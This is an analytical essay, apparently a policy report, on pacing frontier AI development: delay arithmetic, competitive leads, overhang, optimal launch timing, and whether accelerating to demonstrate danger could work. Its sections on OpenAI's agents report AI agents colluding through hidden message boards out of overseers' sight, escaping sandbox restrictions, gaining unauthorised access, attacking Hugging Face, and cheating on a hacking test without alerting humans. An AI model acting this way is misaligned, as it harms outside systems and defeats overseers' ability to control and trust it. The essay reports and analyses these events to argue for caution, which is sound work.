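| 10 years | 7.0% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |

A three-day delay achieves next to nothing at any of these rates. Anthropic's postponement may still have helped, because a company can make a model safer without delaying it much by moving people and compute from capabilities to safety. Another commenter under the same post, who had read Amodei's essay closely, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers this way. Six weeks of extra security work might well reduce the risk more than a three-month delay in which everybody carries on as before.

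The rule also makes safety progress look too steady. Research may produce nothing for years and then solve a large part of the problem, or solve the easy parts and get stuck. Still, anyone who argues for a slowdown of a certain length assumes some rate of safety progress, and it helps to state that rate.

### The case for slowing down, and the letter of 2023

People who feared extinction from AI took a long time to consider slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused them of a double standard. They spent years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it too ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one.

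Grace's main argument is that societies commonly restrain technologies, as they have with nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, over concerns about safety or ethics. Countries have barely pursued cloning and the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement. Economic forces are also weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A slowdown can also be worthwhile without lasting forever or stopping every project.

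These examples refute the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. They are weaker evidence that governments can hold back AI, because cloning offered no way to win a war and never earned anything like AI's revenues. Some of them also show that caution can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

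The Future of Life Institute published its open letter three months after Grace's essay. The letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It suggested that laboratories use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts, but no leading laboratory paused.

Critics questioned how useful the extra time would be. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the debate that followed, points out that alignment researchers had already had something like a pause. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general AI system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The essay also describes alignment and capabilities research as almost inseparable, which would mean that stopping one stalls the other. Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying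 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The critics were probably right about alignment experiments. But a six-month pause in 2023 could also have been used for security and legislation, which don't require a deceptive AI system to study. Another drawback, Bostrom warns, is that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

### What the time is for

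The 2023 question has better answers now, and they differ in how much they depend on access to models near the frontier.

*Alignment research* depends heavily on access to advanced models. Today's models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and whether a change in training removes them. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use its abilities to speed up their work. *Testing* depends on access even more, since a test of last year's model can't show that this year's is safe.

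*Security* doesn't require a new model, but it takes time because companies are far from being able to stop a state's spies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks companies would probably need help to do that.

*Law* and *negotiation* don't require access either, although legislators and diplomats may want evidence from people who have it. Amodei thinks that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

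The design of a slowdown therefore affects what people can do with it. If a developer delays training its next model, alignment researchers have only the old one to work with. Under a waiting period, the new model already exists, so they can spend the 60 days examining it. But a spy could also steal it during that time, which gives a company with poor security a reason to prefer delaying training.

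### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time for alignment. Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small will take many years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

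These claims don't quite contradict each other. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, two years of work would cut it from 20% to 5%. That is a large reduction, but many people would still consider 5% far too high.

But Amodei also writes in his second essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and the disagreement on this point is real. If "very small" means 1%, safety work would have to remove about 78% of the remaining risk each year to get there from 20% in two years. If it removed 50% a year, it would take a little over four years, and at 10% a year it would take about 28. A delay until 2040 would be long enough if safety work removed about a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

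Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise.

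Four kinds of evidence would help to settle this:

- *Trends across models.* If serious misbehaviour keeps falling while capabilities rise, in real use as well as in tests that a model might recognise, Amodei's estimate looks better.
- *Predictions.* Researchers could write down how a training method will change a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and then check. Frequent surprises would mean that they don't yet understand what they are doing.
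- *Blind audits.* One team can deliberately train a hidden flaw into a model and ask another to find it. The important thing is whether the second team keeps succeeding as models get stronger.
- *Automated alignment research.* If AI systems produce alignment results that people can verify, a year could contain what used to be decades of work. If people can't tell good results from bad ones, a year is still only a year.

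Automated research matters most, because it could change the rate of progress by a large factor. The record of 2026 is not encouraging on the others. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems over the summer, and Parrack describes how the company then went through forced pauses, cancelled a release and notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. This suggests that developers couldn't reliably control the models they already had. It is weaker evidence of how fast they are learning, so it makes Amodei's timetable look optimistic but doesn't show that the work will take until 2040.

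Amodei's proposals may not gain the year or two he wants. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait would gain about four months. He also wants governments to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, and the delay from that would depend entirely on how strictly governments did it. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to gain a year, but they think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to put more lasting rules in place.

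### Spending a lead on safety

A common objection to slowing down is that only the careful developers would do it. In the version Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, campaigning for caution slows the United States more than other countries and the most responsible companies more than the rest, so the dangerous AI is built by the people who least heeded the campaign.

A developer can avoid this by slowing down only as much as its lead allows. Bostrom calls this "burning" the lead and finds it relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could outlast its usefulness, or exempt national security work and so push AI research into the military. But a competitor may catch up, ending the developer's slowdown, before the safety work is finished.

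A country's lead limits how long it can delay its AI development without falling behind. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival that continues at full speed. It can stop for six months, or it can go at half speed for twelve, making six months of progress while its rival makes twelve. Either way, the two end up level and the leader's most dangerous AI arrives six months later than it would have. Half speed may be the better choice, because researchers get newer models to study.

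The budget is larger if the rival copies the leader's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too for this reason (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Suppose half of the rival's speed comes from copying. When the leader drops to half speed, the rival drops to three-quarters. The rival then takes 24 months to close a six-month gap. The leader makes 12 months of progress in that time, so the total delay is 12 months, compared with six if the rival didn't copy. In general, if a share s of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, the leader can delay by its lead divided by 1 − s. Nobody knows the value of s, and it would fall as the rival learned to do without the leader's models.

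The United States has a measured lead of six or seven months over China, so it could gain perhaps half a year by slowing down alone, or a year on favourable assumptions about copying. A single company has a much smaller lead, since its nearest competitor is usually another American company. A government therefore has good reason to slow all its companies together.

Parrack thinks the United States has room for a longer slowdown, because its main advantage is in compute. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much compute as China, somewhat more than the sevenfold advantage Wang reports. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the United States could let China catch up and still pull ahead again. It could also match China's research with a fraction of its own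 compute and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary services. Parrack adds that careful development might not slow progress at all if it prevents accidents like OpenAI's, which wasted weeks or months.

This is the best available answer to the fear of losing ground, but it depends on export controls continuing to work. China might also pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. A government that plans to use its lead for alignment work should probably use some of it to improve security first, since espionage could otherwise erase the rest.

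### What happens when the pause ends

An overhang is unused potential that could make progress jump when a pause ends. If companies stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, the chips accumulate. If the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, then after a two-year pause a company could train a model with 16 times the compute of the last one, skipping the steps in between. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way. Bostrom fears that the resulting advance could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems.

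Anthropic's postponement may be a small example, since the January run should recover most of the lost ground.

A government can reduce an overhang by limiting research as well as training, so that algorithms accumulate more slowly. It can also limit chip production, at a much higher economic cost, or lift the restrictions in stages, so that developers have to train and test intermediate models instead of jumping to the largest one they can afford. Larsen and Dean's cap lets companies keep using their chips to serve customers, but a company could switch them back to research on the day the cap ended. A short slowdown creates little overhang, but a long one can create enough that the government needs a plan for ending it.

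Some people go further and say that faster progress now is safer. Grace lists this among the objections to slowing down. They argue that rapid work keeps progress smooth by using up each improvement in chips as it comes, so society can adapt to a series of slightly better systems. They also think safety researchers do their best work just before the dangerous system arrives, so developers should get close quickly and then stop.

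This argument was stronger when people did nearly all the research. Under recursive self-improvement, faster progress today also speeds up the next stage. Progress can also be smooth but too fast to test, as when each step takes a week and a safety test takes a month. The advice to get close and then stop works only if developers recognise the right moment and their rivals let them stop.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing AI from halting it. Halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but a government that paces AI can keep adjusting the speed to what its institutions can handle. This avoids a sudden jump, though it requires officials to judge year after year how fast is too fast.

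### What waiting costs

Every slowdown also delays the benefits of AI, and some people will die because of the delay. About 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

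A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting pays as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. With the rule for declining risk given above, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where r is −ln(1 − g), m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

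| Remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

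Very slow safety progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours short waits because the work is soon done. Some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, adding a 3% annual discount on the future changes the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also assumed to be twice as good, the answer returns to launching at once.

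Bostrom then adds the safety windfall. In one scenario, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI exists, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to wait 1.3 years after AGI exists before launching it. If AGI is five years away but someone could build it immediately, the best plan is to do so and then wait the same 1.3 years.

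*Full speed ahead* condemns Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which it finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The charge is fair to the first half of the motto. Hurrying towards AGI and then pausing works only if the developer is able to pause, and the winner of a close race would have little time to do so. Bostrom acknowledges that leads are only a few months. Nobody has measured the rates of safety progress that the paper assumes for the windfall, and the paper leaves out future generations. Someone who thinks that extinction is terrible partly because it would prevent billions of future lives should wait longer than these tables suggest. Bostrom doesn't claim that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy.

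But the tables don't support going at full speed either. If the risk is 20% and safety work halves it every year, the best wait is 2.6 years, more than seven times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from Amodei's 60-day waiting period. If safety work cuts the risk by only 10% a year, the best wait is still eight months. So a person who cares only about people alive today, and expects them to live 1,400 years if all goes well, could still want a longer delay than the waiting period would bring.

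Delay can also expose people to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from threats such as engineered pathogens, so waiting lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with everything else. If the risk from AI is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of waiting cuts that risk by two percentage points. The dangers that superintelligence would have prevented must total about 2% a year to offset this. That is very high, since humanity would then have less than an even chance of lasting 35 years.

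## Judge the case for accelerating to demonstrate danger

A slowdown gains much more time if rivals join it, but a government that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to join. This can lead people who fear catastrophe to favor accelerating instead, to demonstrate the danger.

### The argument at its strongest

1. Loss of control can begin in any country with a frontier developer, so one country's rules can't prevent it.
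2. Other governments won't stop because of forecasts and arguments. They need to see an AI system do something that plainly threatens them.
3. Today's systems can't do anything frightening enough.
4. Somebody will build systems that can, possibly in secret and without much care.
5. A government that fears catastrophe should therefore build them first, under guard, show the world what they do, and use the alarm to get a treaty.

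A government can accept these steps without thinking that acceleration is safe, as long as it thinks that the world is heading for the same catastrophe anyway, a little more slowly, and that a treaty has almost no chance without a shock.

New capabilities have changed what cautious people ask for. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had felt possible. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable" and wanted stronger rules.

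No prominent author seems to have defended all five steps, but several people have made parts of the argument. *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* (2023) supports speeding up AI where this makes society adapt to the danger. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. According to the essay, it posed little danger but did more than any theoretical argument to make people take AI seriously. A commenter on the essay described the more extreme strategy. If people knew exactly when they would lose control of AI, they could release everything and welcome small disasters until just before that point, then all stop together. The commenter thought this would fail in practice, because nobody knows when that point will come and humanity isn't coordinated enough to stop before it.

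Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the milder argument that some safety research requires very capable models, and that the world will need compelling evidence if such models prove dangerous. This supports working at the frontier but not moving it faster. Most of the reasons for speed that Grace collected in 2022 were about smoother progress and better-timed safety research, so persuading other countries is a fairly new reason.

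### Should people let small failures happen?

A related argument says that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety may work in the same way:

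1. AI will certainly fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle with an implausible conclusion, but think it is hard to escape. An optimist might object that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that a brief lapse can be enough for catastrophe even if safety is usually ahead.

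The case for accelerating depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Someone who thinks alignment research might succeed has a good reason to postpone failure, because the research may prevent it altogether.

The argument also focuses on how bad the first failure is, but whether people stop afterwards matters much more. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. If people carry on after either of them, a final catastrophe kills all 8 billion. The later failure kills 990,000 more people, but it is still better if it makes people even 0.02 percentage points more likely to stop. An early failure might be more likely to make them stop, since it leaves more time to react. The argument gives no reason to expect either failure to be more effective at this.

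Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who thinks that a large first failure would end all climbing forever, but that a small one would be too mild to do so. They call this view somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. The case for accelerating to demonstrate danger depends on a very similar view.

Even if their argument is right, it doesn't support acceleration. It is a reason to prefer that AI fails while it is weak, and a government that speeds up AI development makes AI more powerful by the time it fails.

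### What OpenAI's agents did

Events in 2026 came close to testing the idea of demonstrating danger, although nobody staged them. To find out what its models can do, OpenAI gives difficult hacking tests to AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions.

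On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Other agents did the same, and the store became a message board. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon built another board and found a new way onto the internet.

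They then looked for the test's answers on other companies' computers, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that they were breaking the rules but carried on. A few refused to take part, but investigators found none that told a human.

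The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test checked how an agent reached the answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later.

OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident is strong evidence for two of the three things that loss of control requires, since the agents had a propensity to escape their restrictions and OpenAI gave them the opportunity. It is weaker evidence for the third, because OpenAI could still stop the agents. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

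A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI had tested the agents without the safeguards it gives customers. When it later repeated the test with its normal production setup, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The company also hadn't been running its monitoring system on the original tests, and it believes the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. So people could conclude from the same event either that AI is escaping control or that one company was careless.

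### Did the incident or the resignation change minds?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. The gap makes it possible to separate the effects of the two events a little.

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses training on its latest models | The incident |
| 28 July | 1,224 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support work on tools for slowing down | Progress towards automated AI research, and perhaps the incident |
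| Late August | More than 100 companies warn of AI-powered cyberattacks | The incident and AI's growing hacking ability |
| 9 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agree | The incident and faster AI progress, perhaps with a push from the resignation |
| Mid-September | AI risk becomes a national political issue | Mostly the resignation |
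| November | A leading Chinese party journal warns of a threat to human survival | Unclear |

AI developers reacted before the resignation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading supporter of acceleration, saying the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development". He said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". By late August OpenAI had resumed some work but was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

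It is less clear what prompted the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* is about companies being close to automating AI research. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* connects the letter to the incident by arguing that both concern AI that is capable, misaligned and hard to control. The letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so its organisers may well have started it earlier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the letter asks for the means to slow down if ever necessary, which is less than asking for a slowdown now.

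The resignation reached far more people. Smith reports that Coxon's post got 170 million views and put him on national news. Within days, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. View counts don't measure belief, though, and Sanders had already hosted a panel on existential risk in April.

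Smith can't explain why this resignation had so much more effect than earlier ones, such as Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, but suggests the incident as one possible reason. If so, the effects of the incident and the resignation can't be fully separated, because the incident may have prepared people to listen to Coxon. Most plausibly, the incident convinced many insiders that the danger was close, and the resignation then got the attention of the public and politicians.

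Official policy changed much less. ABC13 Houston reports that Trump accepted the need for some guardrails but argued that winning the race would itself help address the risks. Mike Johnson wanted "one big meeting" with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow down. Neither Johnson nor Jeffries said what Congress should do. The voluntary accord at the White House followed at the end of the month.

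China's first official reaction was hostile. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Two months later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, took the danger much more seriously. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning about models escaping constraints fits the events of the summer, but Beijing and Washington were also discussing AI by then,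 so it is hard to know what prompted the essay.

### Does proof require faster progress?

People who argue for acceleration assume that existing systems can't demonstrate the danger. This is partly true. Researchers had published many experiments in which models lied or tried to escape, and none of them moved Altman as much as the attack on Hugging Face did.

But the attack happened during ordinary development, so OpenAI didn't need to speed up to produce this evidence. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach similar capabilities soon. A government that wants dramatic evidence will therefore probably get more of it at the present pace, and accelerating would only produce it sooner.

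It is also hard to know when the evidence is good enough. The next model can always provide a more convincing demonstration, so a government can always find a reason to build one more. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) similarly argues that people who want to wait for better AI before slowing down will have the same reason to wait another year every year, until it is too late. Governments also need a long time to coordinate, so they have to start before they think a slowdown is urgent.

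### Would the proof come in time?

Suppose AI becomes frightening enough at capability level 60 to convince governments of the danger, and people lose control of it at level 100. If AI advances by 10 levels a year, governments have four years to respond before the catastrophe. If a government doubles that speed, the warning comes sooner, but they have only two years to respond.

A supporter could answer that the government would rush to level 60 and then slow down. This works if its scientists know where both levels are and if its rivals slow down too. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that developers have no good theory of which capabilities are safe. Until alignment is solved, each advance carries a greater risk than the last. A model may also become dangerous after its release, when people find better ways of using it.

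The developer also has to notice what is happening. Nearly ten weeks passed between the first message on the board and the alert that led OpenAI to the swarm. Another ten weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the White House accord. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, governments would have used a large part of the available time just to reach a voluntary agreement. At double the speed, they would have had only three to six months.

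Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, and that an AI that did make one would probably be too weak to show what a superintelligence could do. They add that destruction doesn't grow in proportion to capability, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

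This argument is convincing for a single AI that understands its own position and can wait, but less so for current AIs, which can be brilliant at hacking and foolish about other things. OpenAI's agents got in each other's way and fought over a score they couldn't improve. Systems like these may give several more warnings before any of them can take over, but no one can tell how many.

### Would other governments believe it?

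In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why repeated warnings could make people less concerned. They name it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that an AI was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and everyone correctly dismisses it because the technology is still weak. By the time the technology improves, people have learned to ignore that alarm. A government that staged an unimpressive demonstration could do lasting harm by teaching people to ignore later warnings.

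The reactions of 2026 show that this view is too pessimistic about whether warnings can change what people believe. After years of small warnings, Altman, Amodei and the editors of *Qiushi* still took a larger one seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares never said that a shift was impossible, and they expected a warning to work best where people were already worried, as they were at the AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about action has held up better so far, because the US government has passed no binding law to slow AI down.

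People who start out sceptical may also move very little. In a forecasting exercise run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if an independent evaluator found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They would raise it by less, to 0.25%, if AI had killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They may have expected such a disaster to provoke a response strong enough to make the remaining danger small.

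A government's demonstration is also harder for rivals to believe because they know the government wants to influence them. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes experts who regard American talk of a slowdown as a way to hold China back. One predicts that no company will really slow down, since each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. These experts would probably distrust a frightening film from an American government laboratory. The Hugging Face incident was more believable because it embarrassed OpenAI and because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted its part.

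Good evidence also reaches China without a new demonstration. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays about advanced AI. The summaries were often urgent and credible, although they tended to avoid discussing the Communist Party's control or competition with the United States.

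### Would they stop, or hurry?

Demonstrating that AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. If an AI swarm broke into a well-defended company, someone who fears losing control of AI would see a reason for caution, but someone who fears an enemy would see the swarm as a weapon.

The incident produced both reactions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop and share open security technology. Hugging Face hadn't been able to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones, so the alliance's founders concluded that defenders needed more access to AI. In August, a letter from over 100 companies said that the world had only a "limited window" to prepare for worse attacks. Both responses are sensible ways to improve defences, but neither requires anyone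 to stop building more capable models.

Politicians who worried about China also tended to keep their policy. According to Qi, two days after calling for a meeting, Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies responsible for what they created while staying ahead of China. In Tan's model, too, a warning shot helps little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

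People have misused or ignored many past warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the United States answered the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and researchers still debate whether it came from a laboratory. The pandemic could have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but such research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. After a biological attack that used AI, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.

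*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* opens its defence of acceleration with nuclear weapons. It credits the mathematician John von Neumann with helping to build them and later helping to develop the deterrence that prevented a nuclear war. But the atomic bomb is also the best example of a demonstration that made a rival speed up. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, and it and the United States built tens of thousands of warheads before agreeing to reduce them.

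The physicist Leó Szilárd tried an easier way to show people a danger. A security expert in the TechRadar article recalls that in 1950 Szilárd publicly described a cobalt bomb whose fallout might make the earth uninhabitable. He wanted people to understand where the technology could lead, and wasn't proposing that anyone build the bomb.

How people respond to a shock depends a lot on which plans are ready, so a government that hopes for a treaty after a warning would do better to draft it now and find out who would sign. This work would be useful whether the warning came from its own laboratory or someone else's.

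### Would the demonstration give the technology away?

A government that wants to frighten its rivals with a demonstration has to build a model they would like to have. If they steal or distil it, the demonstration speeds them up too. Theft may be hard to prevent. OpenAI's own agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a hostile intelligence service might be able to do the same.

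Keeping the model secret doesn't entirely solve the problem, because other developers learn something just from knowing that a method works. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a model to reason step by step. For a few years only a small group knew about it. Once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models' capabilities rose significantly.

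Secrecy also makes the demonstration less convincing. Chinese scientists would want to examine the system, repeat the test and rule out a trick. More access would make them more likely to believe the result, but it would also let them learn more about how to build the system. A demonstration with a model that everyone already has would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't require accelerating.

### Cheaper ways to produce evidence

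*Controlled experiments on existing models* are the most obvious alternative. Researchers can recreate the conditions of an incident in a sealed environment, change one thing at a time and see what happens. OpenAI found in such a test that its normal safeguards could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Another useful experiment would be to give agents tasks that they can't complete. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If impossible tasks reliably make agents break rules, researchers can demonstrate this repeatedly, to anyone, without a more capable model.

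The one real disadvantage of such experiments is that people can say the researchers contrived the situation or the model was playing a role, as sceptics said about many earlier results. It helps to ask sceptics beforehand what result would change their minds, and to let them design part of the test.

*Shared incident reports* avoid this objection because they describe real events. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes METR's proposal that companies log every case of an agent clearly violating its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A long record of similar failures at several companies is harder to dismiss than one spectacular failure at OpenAI.

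The reports depend on developers noticing and admitting problems, and investigations can be shallow. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days to reconstruct the Hugging Face incident. Basu notes that they covered only a narrow part of it and relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or confidently made mistakes. Giving outside investigators more time and access would cost far less than training a new frontier model.

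*Joint testing* would do most to convince a rival government, because its own experts would see the result. American and Chinese scientists could agree on a test and run it on an open-weight model that both countries already have, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. The main obstacles are political. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found signs that people in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, may be influencing China's leaders. But it expected cooperation to be difficult because of hawkish attitudes in both countries and Washington's emphasis on AI's opportunities. It also suspected that Beijing supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

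None of these methods is certain to persuade a government that doesn't want to stop, but neither is acceleration. These methods can fail without bringing the catastrophe closer, so it makes sense to try them first.

### When the argument could still hold

A rough calculation shows how much the argument needs. Suppose a supporter gives each premise a fairly generous chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are:

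| Premise | Chance |
|---|---|
| Proof requires capabilities that ordinary development won't provide soon enough | 50% |
| It arrives before the point of no return | 80% |
| Other governments believe it | 70% |
| They decide to stop rather than hurry | 50% |
| The demonstration doesn't give them the technology | 80% |

The chance that all five hold is about 11%. If success would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, the plan lowers the risk by about 1.7 percentage points on average. It does more harm than good if acceleration adds more than about 1.9 points to the risk when the plan fails. These numbers are invented, but a supporter should be able to substitute their own and defend the result.

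The argument is most likely to hold under the loss-of-control threat model. For it to work, AI would have to improve gradually enough that a frightening failure comes long before an unstoppable one, and rivals would have to be undecided about racing. The government would also need very good security and a long lead, so that it could stop after the demonstration. But a government with a long lead would not need to accelerate, because it could build the system at the ordinary pace, test it in secure conditions and invite others to watch.

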